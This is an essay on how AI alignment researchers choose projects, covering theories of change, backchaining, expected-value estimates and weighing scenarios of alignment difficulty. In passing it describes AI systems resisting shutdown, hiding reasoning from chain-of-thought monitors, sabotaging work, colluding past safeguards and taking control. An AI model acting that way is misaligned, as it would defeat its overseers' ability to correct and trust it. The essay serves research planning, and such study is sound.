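# Choosing alignment research projects by working backward from their impact

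## What it means to choose research by working backward from its impact

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. It makes up much of AI safety. Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, defines AI safety as technical work meant to keep future "cognitive systems" from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

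Two problems listed on the *Orthodox Problems* page of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) show what could go wrong. The first is that human values are complex and depend on context, so they are hard to specify formally, and a small error could have catastrophic results. The second is that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification, because it will probably not reach the goal once it is switched off or given a different one. The outcomes that worry researchers range from people losing control of important systems to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), as Stephen McAleese summarises it, they argue that humanity will almost certainly die out if anyone builds a superintelligent AI soon. Many researchers think the danger is much smaller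 but still large enough to spend a career on.

Someone who wants to reduce this risk can choose from many projects but has little information to guide the choice. The essay *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* gives typical advice, which is to build your own model of the threat first, then ask of each existing approach what its theory of impact is, what picture of the risk it assumes, and whether anyone can make progress on it. Other advisers recommend following curiosity and choosing problems that researchers can make progress on now, and they warn that working backward from impact narrows research too early.

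A *theory of impact*, or *theory of change*, is a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the outcome its authors want, here a lower risk of AI catastrophe. One example is the theory behind chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. In the version of the theory given in Arb Research's survey, this text provides a readable signal of the model's intentions, a human or AI supervisor reads it and spots deception or cheating, and the supervisor can then step in before any harm occurs. As the survey also states, this works only if the text reflects the model's real reasoning and continues to do so when training puts pressure on it.

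*Backchaining* means choosing work by starting from the desired outcome and repeatedly asking what would have to come just before it. The alignment group Orthogonal does this strictly. It starts with "an at least remotely plausible story for how the world is saved" and reasons back to two requirements: a mathematically stated goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and an AI design that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. The group works on these and leaves aside questions such as what the language model GPT-4 wants. It thinks such questions are confusing because they are the wrong ones to ask.

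*Forward-chaining* is the opposite approach. The researcher starts with what is interesting, promising or feasible now and asks later what it is good for. Forward-chainers can have theories of impact too, but they tend to write them after they have results, whereas a backchainer needs one before the project starts. A theory of impact in the introduction to a finished paper is therefore little evidence of how the researchers chose the project.

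### Where the two ideas come from

Theory of change comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* traces the idea to evaluation models of the late 1950s and to later "logframes", which set out a causal chain from a programme's inputs and activities to its outputs and outcomes. Candid's *What is a "Theory of Change"?* dates the term to the early 1990s, when American foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", programmes that attacked poverty in one area on many fronts at once. Evaluators found these programmes hard to assess because the people who ran them had seldom spelled out how they expected change to happen.

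Carol Weiss, who popularised the term, shows what spelling it out involves in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). Her example is a programme that trains disadvantaged young people for work. For the programme to succeed, young people have to hear about it, sign up and attend regularly. The trainers have to teach skills that employers want, the trainees have to learn them and look for work, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job. Any of these steps can fail, and in practice several do. Weiss reports that in the best cases such programmes raise the employment rate by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. One San Diego scheme that policy circles hailed as a great success led its control group by about 6 percent after two years, and part of that lead had faded by the fifth. Weiss also lists rival explanations for why young people lack work, which the sponsors may never have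 considered. If the local economy has few entry-level jobs, for example, good training will not help much.

Weiss wanted evaluators to collect data at every step and find out where the chain broke. *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a later guide from the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change, also asks planners to document early and intermediate outcomes as they occur. People who use the term "theory of change" have not always followed this practice. In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Patricia Rogers reviewed ten years of the method and found that it was widely used, often simplistically. Alignment researchers have also changed its purpose. They use a theory of change mainly to choose work that nobody has begun, and they cannot observe the last step in the chain.

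Backward chaining has a separate and much older history in problem solving. The mathematician George Polya took it from Pappus, a Greek geometer who advised assuming the result has already been found and asking what could have led to it. Polya illustrates the method in *How to solve it* (1945) with a puzzle about bringing exactly six quarts of water from a river using only a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail. Most people work forward, filling and emptying the pails to see what amounts they get. They get five quarts by pouring from the large pail into the small one, start again, and may reach six by accident.

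The backward solver pictures the large pail with six quarts in it and asks what could have come just before. The solver could get there from a full large pail by pouring off exactly three quarts, which is possible if the small pail already holds one quart. To get that one quart, the solver can fill the large pail and pour off four quarts twice. The solver then carries out the steps in the opposite order.

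Polya writes that the one-quart step is hard to find unless the solver has seen it before, perhaps by accident while playing with the pails. Working backward can therefore depend on what the solver discovered earlier by exploring forward, which complicates the contrast between the two.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later built the method into some of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. The chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* describes backward chaining with the question, "If I'm at the goal, what steps did I need to arrive here?" Theorem-proving software still works this way, whereas forward-chaining programs start with the known facts and apply rules to see what follows. In both the puzzle and the software, the goal has an exact description, the permitted moves are known, and anyone can check the answer, but none of this is true of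 alignment research.

### One researcher, two ways of choosing

Suppose a researcher has six months and some skill at training small language models. She has noticed that one of her models writes shorter and vaguer reasoning as training goes on, although its answers keep getting better.

If she forward-chains, she tries to find out why. She plots the vagueness against the amount of training, repeats the run on other models, and learns after some weeks that the effect depends on how the training rewards short answers. She then runs a follow-up experiment. Near the end, she asks what the finding is useful for. It may matter to people who monitor models' reasoning or to people who want models to run more cheaply, or it might not matter to anyone.

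A researcher who backchains starts from an averted catastrophe and asks what led to that outcome. Perhaps a developer withdrew a model after catching it sabotaging its work. The developer caught it because a monitor flagged the sabotage in the model's written reasoning. The monitor could do this because the reasoning still reflected what the model was doing, which means the developer knew which training methods make reasoning misleading and had avoided them. If the researcher finds that nobody has compared the common methods on this point, her project is to plant the same misbehaviour in several models, train each by a different method, and measure how often a monitor still catches it.

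She could do both projects with the same models and skills, but she would have different reasons to stop. If she is working forward, she drops a line of work when it stops yielding results or being interesting. If she is working backward, she should drop it as soon as a link in the chain fails, even if the experiments are going well. For example, her comparison loses most of its value if AI developers move to models that do not reason in words. Working backward, she would also have passed over the odd finding about vagueness unless she saw how it affected the monitor.

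### Why a project can fail without anyone noticing

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the employment figure that a job-training programme produces, because the outcome they care about lies in the future and will happen at most once. A catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it, and if none happens, nobody can rerun history without a particular project to find out whether that project mattered.

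Research has impact only if other people take it up and it lowers the risk once they use it. Researchers can see take-up through citations, funding, users, or a request from an AI company for the code, but they get almost no feedback on whether the work lowers the risk. A useless safety method can keep its citations and grants, even though a company with a useless product would eventually run out of customers. When a project does no good, or does harm, and the people behind it do not realise, it is called a *hidden failure*.

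Poor execution is easier to spot than a wrong choice of problem or solution, because the code does not run or another team cannot reproduce the result. A team that picks the wrong problem can fully fix a fault that has little to do with catastrophe. A team can also pick the wrong solution to a real problem, such as a lie detector that catches lies researchers deliberately trained into a model but misses the lies a more capable system would tell on its own. Such a detector could be worse than none if a developer relied on it and released a model it would otherwise have held back.

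Tests of whether AI models deceive people show how hard it would be to recognise research that produces papers but has little impact. Arb Research lists 13 outputs from this agenda in the year to November 2025, with funding from AI companies and universities. It also records the main criticism, that the test scenarios are contrived. If the critics are right, much of this work is little help in predicting how dangerous systems will behave, even though the number of papers would be the same.

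In a settled science, a newcomer can trust that the field's recognized open problems are worth solving. Alignment researchers have many partial approaches but don't agree on which of them, if any, would be enough. Backchainers conclude that researchers have to think about impact for themselves, and that even a rough forecast can rule out a project with an obvious gap in the steps from its results to its intended impact. Forward-chainers conclude from the same disagreement that such forecasts deserve little trust. Much of the dispute is about how well people can predict which research will be useful.

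### How common the practice has become

The 2025 *Shallow Review* sorts about 800 links into 74 research agendas, nearly all of which have a "Theory of change" heading. An earlier edition, the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, used the same heading. A typical entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), covers work that applies light tools for looking inside AI models to concrete safety problems. It gives a description and a theory of change of about a sentence each, some names, an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time workers and a list of outputs.

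These entries are good evidence that people in the field expect an agenda to have a theory of change, but weaker evidence that anyone used one to choose a project. Arb Research's reviewers call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The largest body of work in the survey is "iterative alignment", in which developers adjust a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on it and describe it as leaderless and "unselfconscious". Its theory of change is mostly a list of assumptions, including that relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. It reads like a reconstruction of what would have to be true for the work to be enough. The survey also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying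 that he rarely gets to choose what anyone works on, because researchers will work on what they are going to work on.

Training programmes teach the practice more directly. BlueDot Impact, a London startup that runs AI safety courses, offers a free self-paced exercise called *Personal Theory of Impact*. It is for people who have taken BlueDot's introductory strategy course or know the equivalent, and it takes at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants write a one- or two-page brief on what they would work on full-time for six months, and why. They also log the people they spoke to, what they tried or built, and what they learned from each. Half of this is effectively forward-chaining, since BlueDot tells participants to find out where they fit by building and testing quick prototypes. BlueDot says it has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making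 AI go well. Those figures cover all its courses, so they do not show how many people did this exercise or whether it improved their choices.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the dispute

The cleanest test would randomly assign researchers to one method or the other and compare how much each group reduced the risk. Nobody can measure that reduction, so the test can't be run and the available evidence is less direct.

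Formal argument can show which project a researcher should prefer given certain probabilities and values, and how much that choice depends on them, but the researcher has to get the probabilities and values from somewhere else. Experienced researchers can describe how they chose their own projects, which tells a newcomer what has worked for somebody, but successful researchers remember their reasons selectively and unsuccessful ones are seldom asked. The recent history of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a case we can examine more closely, because researchers there followed one direction for years and then reassessed it by its usefulness.

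Studies of science funding cover far more projects and can compare directed with undirected research. However, they measure papers, patents and medicines, and a reader has to decide how well those indicate a lower risk of catastrophe. In some experiments, people or AI models judge research ideas before anyone has carried them out. These experiments test whether anyone can pick the better idea in advance, a narrower question that matters a great deal to backchainers. Records of how people enter the field can show whether an early project is useful mainly for its findings or for the skills and contacts the researcher gains. If the skills and contacts matter more, a beginner has less reason to worry about the project's own theory of impact.

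## The calculation behind working backward

Researchers are often advised to write a theory of impact as a story, with more specific detail than a careful forecaster would include. The added detail makes the story less likely to come true, but the researcher only wants to know whether at least one route leads from her work to the intended outcome. If she cannot describe one, she has a strong reason to choose another project.

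Suppose she is thinking of joining the team at an AI company that runs biorisk evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She starts with the outcome she wants, a lower chance that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. Developers could lower that chance by learning to build such a system safely or by not building an unsafe one. She drops any plan that helps with neither. An evaluation gives people information about a model but doesn't change it, so her plan can only work by keeping developers from building an unsafe system.

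For a test result to do that, somebody has to face a decision that the result could change, such as whether to release a model, train it further or regulate it. The company's managers will probably listen to their own testers more than to outsiders, which is a reason to join the company. The managers also have to take the danger of biological weapons seriously enough to hold back a product, and they have to be able to learn something useful about that danger from the test she works on.

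She then asks whether each step is realistic. The biggest assumption is that the managers would slow down or add safeguards because of a bad result. If she doubts that, she has little reason to take the job, however good the tests are. If she believes it, she doesn't need to recheck every step every week, and can ask only whether each new test provides information about the danger and whether the danger is bad enough to change the company's plans.

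Working backward can show that a project helps without showing that it is the best one available. Suppose someone wants an international agreement on superintelligent AI. An agreement needs politicians, politicians respond somewhat to voters, voters warm to ideas they hear often, and this person's friends are voters. So talking to friends about extinction risk does help. Meeting a legislator or writing for a large audience might help far more, but this reasoning doesn't compare those options. To compare projects, the researcher has to estimate how likely each step is and how much the result would matter.

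### From a story to a number

*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, who had been through a training programme for alignment researchers, uses to rank projects. The first is whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of existential catastrophe or, better, estimate how many microdooms it would avert. A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe, so cutting the risk from 20 percent to 19.9999 percent averts one.

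To make the estimate, the researcher gives each step a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it holds if all the earlier steps have held. She multiplies these together, then multiplies the product by the reduction in risk she expects if everything works. Here is an example for a project on a new safety test, with invented numbers:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
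|---|---|---|
| The project gives a clear result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An AI company acts on it | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| The method still applies to the models that matter | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| The risk arises in the way the project assumes | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Nobody else would have done the work | 0.5 | 0.006 |

Suppose the project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms, if all five steps hold. Its expected value is then 0.006 × 100 = 0.6 microdooms. The 100 has to be estimated for a world in which the risk arises as assumed. If the researcher had already reduced it because the risk might arise some other way, she would be counting the 0.2 twice.

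Even 0.6 microdooms is a lot. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* equates one microdoom with about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. The best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate one microdoom is worth $40 million. The invented project would then be worth $24 million, which should make the researcher suspicious of her inputs if she plans to do it alone in six months. One reader of Sherburn's list doubted that solo projects ever reach a microdoom and suggested counting in nanodooms, which are a thousand times smaller.

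*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also estimates the value of a whole career, using three deliberately simple models. The first assumes that growing the workforce from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that each additional person would contribute equally, which gives about 10 microdooms per person. The second assumes diminishing returns up to an ideal workforce of 100,000 and a total cut of 20 points, which gives 49 microdooms for the next person to join. The third assumes that the existing 350 people cut the risk by 10 points and that a few of them account for most of that cut, which gives an average of 286 microdooms per person and a median of 31. The results are large mainly because each model assumes the field has a large total effect. The models don't help much in choosing between two projects, because none of them accounts for which project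 a person works on.

The step about other people usually gets too little thought. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* points out that dividing the field's total effect by the number of researchers gives the average contribution, but a newcomer needs to know what one more person adds. That is probably less, since a field of 500 researchers should have well over half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. If a researcher doesn't do a particular project, somebody else will usually do it later. Doing it now then only makes the result available sooner, which matters only if someone needs it before the other team would have finished.

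### How wrong the number can be

If the five probabilities in the table are all double what they should be, or all half, the answer is wrong by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and the project could be worth as little as 0.02 microdooms or as much as 19. Independent errors would partly cancel. If each estimate were equally likely to be double or half the truth, all five would err in the same direction only one time in 16, and the typical error would be a factor of about five. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a researcher who likes her project will tend to be too hopeful about every step. The calculation also depends on the 100 microdooms, which is probably the hardest number to estimate.

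*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how quickly such differences grow. It estimates the years of life saved per researcher at 830 with low inputs and about 5 million with median ones, and few people in the field would call either set of inputs absurd. The median inputs assume six times as many years of life to save and a quarter as many researchers to divide them among. They also replace a 1 percent chance of a 1 percent cut in risk with a 50 percent chance of a 5 percent cut, which multiplies the result by 250. Together, these changes make the estimate about 6,000 times larger.

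Long chains can also produce estimates that are too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which makes about 1.6 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance by the same method was 25 percent, while the prediction market price implied 74 percent. Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably did not imagine how he would see the race once Trump had won the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four hard tests is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fifth should look easier.

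The same holds for research. If a company has already changed its plans because of one safety test, it is probably the kind of company that will keep the test up to date for later models. Conditioning can also lower a number. Other researchers would probably have looked for a result that is clear and that companies want, so the last 0.5 in the table may be too high. Forecasters are also often reluctant to write down a number close to one. Five steps that each have a 90 percent chance give 59 percent together, but a cautious researcher who writes 70 percent for each gets 17 percent. A single story also leaves out other ways the work might turn out to be useful.

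Choosing between projects adds an upward bias. Suppose ten projects are all really worth 0.6 microdooms, and each of the five probabilities in each estimate is independently as likely to be double the truth as half of it. The highest of the ten estimates will be at least eight times too high about 87 percent of the time, and 32 times too high about 27 percent of the time. A researcher who picks the project with the highest estimate is therefore picking mostly on luck. Even if her estimates for each project are right on average, the one she picks will tend to be too high because she is selecting for overestimates. She can reduce this bias by moving every estimate toward what similar projects usually achieve, with the largest adjustments for those with the least reliable inputs.

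In alignment, nobody knows what similar projects usually achieve. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a 2011 warning by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky against taking expected values literally, even when they are unbiased. The commenter also notes that the effects of global health charities are hard to estimate, even though these charities get much quicker and clearer feedback than AI safety groups do.

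The table leaves out harm. A 0.6 percent chance that the project raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points, as a misleading test could, would cancel its whole benefit. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thinks that the hard part is having a positive effect at all, since even worthless work takes up other people's attention. That seems too strong as a general rule, but a researcher who cannot rule out a 1 percent chance of doing comparable harm does not know whether her 0.6 should be positive or negative.

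People who use these calculations often don't rely on them heavily. The post that drew this objection uses very conservative inputs to estimate that a safety researcher is worth a few million dollars a year. Its writer now endorses the estimate only as a way to show what sceptical assumptions imply, and advises readers to enter their own numbers. According to *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset*, explicit expected-value calculations are often not central to how funders make grants. Nick Beckstead, who ran the philanthropic Future Fund, said it used rough calculations of this kind for a minority of its grants.

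The exercise is still worth doing, mainly for what the researcher learns while filling in the table. She may notice that she has no idea who would use the result, or that the plan depends on a company doing something it has never done. She can also see which numbers she can change. She cannot do much about whether the risk arises in the way she assumes, but she might double the chance that a company acts by asking its staff, before she starts, what result would change their minds. Comparisons are more reliable than totals when projects have steps in common. If two projects concern the same danger, the same company and the same models, the probabilities for those shared steps cancel, and she only has to judge the steps that differ. Some of the remaining numbers depend on how AI develops, and she can treat those separately by asking in which futures the result would matter.

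### What to work on first

A researcher whose plan has several parts has to decide where to begin. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* considers an agenda that needs solutions to three problems, A, B and C, where C may be impossible. It recommends starting with C, because months spent on A are wasted if C can't be solved. A is still tempting, particularly if it gives quick feedback, because the researcher feels that she is making progress. The essay allows an exception for working on A first because it will help with C or show whether C can be solved.

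Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, gives a version of this from X, the research company he heads. If the job is to get a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal, he says, people will build the pedestal before training the monkey, so that they have something to show the boss. His real example is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into fuel. Making the fuel was fairly straightforward, but the hard question was whether it could compete on cost within five years. The team concentrated on that question and eventually shut itself down. This is a single case chosen by the head of the company, but it shows that the hardest part of a technical project need not be technical.

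"Hardest" mixes together how likely a part is to fail and how long it takes to find out. These pull in different directions, since a likely failure is a reason to start with a part and a long test is a reason to leave it until later. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the mathematics of this kind of choice. When every part has to work and the parts fail independently, the cheapest way to find out whether the whole will work is to test the parts in increasing order of

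*cost of the test ÷ probability that the part fails*.

The researcher from the previous section wants to know which training methods make a model's written reasoning misleading. She has to build software that can train models by all the common methods, which takes 12 weeks and has a 10 percent chance of failing. She also has to plant a misbehaviour that survives further training, which she can try on one small model in 6 weeks, with a 50 percent chance of failing. Finally, she needs developers who would change their training because of her result. She can find out whether there are any in a week of conversations, and there is a 30 percent chance that there are none.

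Dividing the weeks each part takes by its chance of failure gives 120 for the software, 12 for the misbehaviour and about 3 for the conversations. She should therefore talk to the developers first, then try to plant the misbehaviour, and build the software last. She spends 1 week on the conversations, has a 70 percent chance of needing the next 6 weeks, and a 35 percent chance of needing the last 12, for an average of 9.4 weeks. If she starts with the misbehaviour, the part most likely to fail, and then talks to the developers, the average is 10.7 weeks. If she starts with the software because she knows how to write it, and leaves the conversations until last, the average is 17.9 weeks. Her chance of success is 31.5 percent in every case, so the better order only lets her find out sooner when the plan won't work.

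She can often do better by checking whether each part is feasible before finishing any of them. She might spend a day trying to plant the misbehaviour by hand, or an hour reading examples from a dataset she was about to spend a month cleaning, and learn most of what she needs to know. She builds the full version once no part looks likely to make the plan fail.

The rule has limits. Ünlüyurt notes that when the parts do not fail independently, finding the best order becomes NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Research problems are seldom independent, because solving one often changes how hard another is. Several people who replied to *Focus on the Hardest Part First* pointed out that easier problems can supply the tools and intuition for the hard one, and that the hard one may have no solution. One commenter would first ask whether there is any reason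 to think the hard problem can be solved, whether most of the value is available without solving it, and whether there is an easy way to check the approaches to the easier problems. The commenter's example was an app for finding childcare, whose founders could spend years on a theoretical limit of distributed databases when occasional stale data would do no great harm.

The essay's writer replied that a childcare company can make some money after solving only some of its problems, whereas alignment requires solving all of them. In the writer's view, a developer who understands 90 percent of what is necessary and releases the system anyway would still lose control of it. The commenter disputed that alignment is a chain that fails if any one link does, and expected work on the easier problems to be worth something even if nobody ever solves the hard one.

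### Whether a plan has to be complete

Nate Soares argues that most alignment agendas skip a step that any successful plan must include. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will spread quickly to many new kinds of task, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. A project can meet all its own goals without making progress on this problem.

This is a serious complaint because a plan works only if every step succeeds. Suppose the neglected step has a 2 percent chance of success, and a team raises another step's chance from 50 to 90 percent. The plan's chance of success rises by at most 0.8 percentage points, because it still fails almost every time at the neglected step. If the team instead left the other step at 50 percent and raised the neglected one from 2 to 6 percent, the plan would gain up to 2 points. A researcher who agrees with Soares should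 therefore want to see the whole plan before working on any part of it.

Other safety researchers think this standard rejects useful work, and they object in particular to judging a method by whether it would hold against an unlimited intelligence. Security engineers try to make attacks harder and use several layers of defence, without expecting to make attacks impossible. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all dangerous actions, 12.5 percent get through. Improving one safeguard to 75 percent reduces that to 6.25 percent, even if the other two stay the same. These researchers add that people can learn when they are wrong by working on present systems, and that a method has to exist for some time before anyone should trust it in a crisis. Someone who studies only a hypothetical superintelligence gets little of this feedback and may not be able to tell whether she is making progress.

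Their argument depends on the safeguards failing separately. A system much more capable than the people and machines guarding it might find a way past all three at once, and AI systems set to watch one another might collude. Those who favour partial measures acknowledge both dangers and conclude that developers should avoid letting one system get far ahead of the rest, and that defensive systems have to improve along with the ones they guard against. In the exchange over *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a commenter thought the disagreement might depend on whether a single self-improving system takes control of the future or no one system ever can. Soares's demand for a complete plan is reasonable if one system can take control, but a partial safeguard can be worth having on its own if power stays spread among many. The calculation cannot settle this, because the researcher has already taken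 a side when she decides whether to multiply the steps as a chain or count her project as one layer among several.

A researcher can also work backward without a complete plan for success. She describes how a disaster could happen and looks for a step she could prevent. In one such story, people build AI systems much more capable than themselves, the systems pursue large, long-term goals of their own, those goals conflict with what people want, and the systems gain control. All four steps are necessary for the disaster, so preventing any one of them is enough.

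She expands the steps that look least certain. She might doubt that training has to produce systems with large goals, and ask what in the training would cause this. This gives her research questions, such as which tasks a system can do well without goals, or how to keep a goal learned on small tasks from growing in scope. She could also ask how to make a system safe even when its developers have specified its goal slightly wrong. Many people find a story of failure easier to write in detail than a story of success, because they already have some idea of what they fear. The order of work changes too. When any one success is enough, Ünlüyurt's rule is to try the options in increasing order of resources needed divided by chance of success, so she begins with the step that seems to need the fewest resources relative to her chance of breaking it.

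The benefit of breaking one story depends on how many others there are. If one story accounts for the whole risk, breaking it removes the risk. But if there are five independent stories, each with a 20 percent chance of coming true, the total risk is 67 percent, and breaking one lowers it only to 59 percent. People who expect disaster unless somebody finds a positive reason for safety believe there are many more than five stories, most of which nobody has written down, so for them breaking one does little to reduce the risk. The approach suits researchers who think that AI will probably turn out well unless something specific goes wrong, provided they correctly identify what that is.

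## Asking in which possible futures a result would matter

The safety-test project in the previous section had a 20 percent chance that the risk would arise in the way it assumed. A single number for that step hides a good deal, because a project can be useless in one future and very useful in another. Many alignment researchers therefore sort the possible futures into *worlds*, which differ in facts that a project's value depends on, such as how hard alignment is or how soon powerful AI arrives. They estimate how much risk the project would remove in each world, multiply that by the world's probability and add up the results:

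*value of a project = sum over all worlds of (probability of the world × risk the project removes there).*

*Different senses of alignment by default*, a post on AI policy, gives the clearest written version of this approach. It multiplies the probability of a world by the value of an intervention there and by the intervention's tractability. Value and tractability together correspond to the risk removed. The post advises concentrating on "affectable worlds", those in which people's choices make the most difference.

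A project makes little difference in futures that are almost certain to go well or badly without it. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.1. If the chance of a good outcome was 50 percent, it rises to 52.4 percent. If the chance was 1 percent or 99 percent, it rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly 25 times less.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Project A improves a method that developers already use to make models behave well. Project B looks for ways to catch models that hide what they are trying to do. The table gives the percentage points of risk that each project would remove.

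| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is middling | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

A researcher who gives the three worlds probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent gets 0.04 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.44 points for A and 0 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42 for B, so she chooses A. A colleague who gives them 20, 40 and 40 percent gets 0.42 for A and 0.72 for B, so he chooses B, even though they agree about what each project would do in each world. If the middling world stays at 40 percent, B overtakes A once the hard world's probability passes 21.25 percent, and hardly anyone can tell whether they believe the hard world is 20 or 22 percent likely.

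Neither project will show which researcher was right, so each could publish a good result and keep the belief that made her choose her project. If A succeeds, current models will behave better, but that could happen in both an easy world and a hard one where later models behave well only while someone is watching. B might catch every deception that researchers plant in today's models without showing whether future models will deceive anyone.

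If she can't decide between the two sets of probabilities, she can still compare how much she would lose by choosing wrongly. She would lose 0.02 points by choosing B if the first set is right, and 0.30 by choosing A if the second is right. That favours B, provided she trusts the table. But people who expect alignment to be hard often also expect most methods to fail, and if B removed 0.7 points in the hard world instead of 1.5, A would be the better choice under both sets.

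### How hard alignment turns out to be

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a version of this heuristic to plan its research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

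Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. If the pessimistic one turned out true, the company planned to use the failure of its own methods as evidence that the world should stop. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Christopher Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a discussion of the essay why much of the company's work suited the easier scenarios. In those scenarios, the work might raise the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 30 percent, which made it the most efficient use of additional effort. Staff views averaged out to roughly equal weight on all the possibilities, because almost no evidence favoured any of them. The company also thought work on easy methods could help in harder scenarios, since researchers could try the simplest method first, see where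 it failed and move on to the next. Many pessimistic stories also involve simple methods that seem to work and then break down, and researchers need those methods before they can study the breakdown.

One reader replied that the scenarios call for conflicting actions. Building larger models quickly to study them does little harm if alignment is easy, but it is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible and deception appears abruptly as models grow. The reader also complained that a company that gives every scenario equal weight can answer any objection by pointing to a different scenario.

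Here too, the researcher has to allow for the harm a project might do, which may occur in only one of the worlds. Suppose project A would make developers overconfident in the hard world and raise the risk there by 0.5 points. With the first researcher's probabilities, A's value falls from 0.44 to 0.34, and B becomes the better choice. Very cautious plans can also do harm in one world. *Different senses of alignment by default* raises the concern that policies designed for a world where alignment is intractable could backfire in one where it is tractable.

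That post uses five levels of difficulty. At the first, advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it. At the second, market incentives alone are enough for companies to avoid disaster. At the third, companies also need ordinary laws and a normal amount of concern among their staff. The fourth level is "tractable alignment", where special effort is necessary and likely to succeed. At the fifth, disaster is likely unless governments radically restrict AI development. The writer gives the fourth level a little less than 50 percent but thinks it may still dominate the calculation, because special effort is mostly wasted at the first three levels and faces enormous political obstacles at the fifth. The writer's own work also assumes the fourth level, so the heuristic supports what the writer was already doing.

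Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, later returned to the question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger uses a scale on which alignment could be as hard as inventing the steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Hubinger expects developers to cope if they can detect and evaluate the problems they face, but has seen little evidence against Apollo-level difficulty. If that is right, experience with more capable models has done little to settle the probabilities that researchers need for this calculation.

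### When powerful AI arrives and what it is like

A project that needs four years removes no risk in a future where dangerous systems arrive in two.

Whether future AI systems will resemble today's is a harder question, because it affects which research is relevant at all. Someone who expects them to be larger versions of present language models will value detailed studies of those models and doubt that a general theory of intelligent agents can be ready in time. If future systems work on other principles, much of what people learn about language models won't apply, but the general theory still may. Two researchers who disagree about this can each sincerely conclude that the other's project wouldn't matter in most of the futures they consider.

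Some people hope to influence which future happens by designing a kind of AI that is easier to align. Their work matters only if someone builds it. They can argue that developers would want to switch to a design with a demonstrated solution to alignment, which is plausible if the design is nearly as capable as its rivals. If it is years behind, developers will probably keep building what they have.

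### How much companies and governments are willing to do

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted possible futures by how hard people try to prevent a disaster. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from July 2026, describes the two extremes. In Plan D, roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, countries make and enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development down. Plans B and C lie in between. Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, and has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 percent.

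A researcher who expects Plan D should be wary of methods that are expensive or slow down a product, because ten people with a small budget can't impose them on a company. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thinks ten thoughtful people in such a world could still reduce the risk substantially. He notes that far more of the people worried about the risk would be outside the company than inside, so he recommends research that outsiders can do and hand over. The July 2026 essay similarly suggests a shared library of ready-made safety techniques that developers could adopt instead of each building their own.

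A researcher may also come to see the problem as easier to solve but companies as less willing to address it. Shlegeris, whom the essay quotes, used to think that preventing misalignment would take fundamental new insights. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably deal with much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to adopt. For someone who shares both views, making a known measure easier to adopt may be worth more than inventing another.

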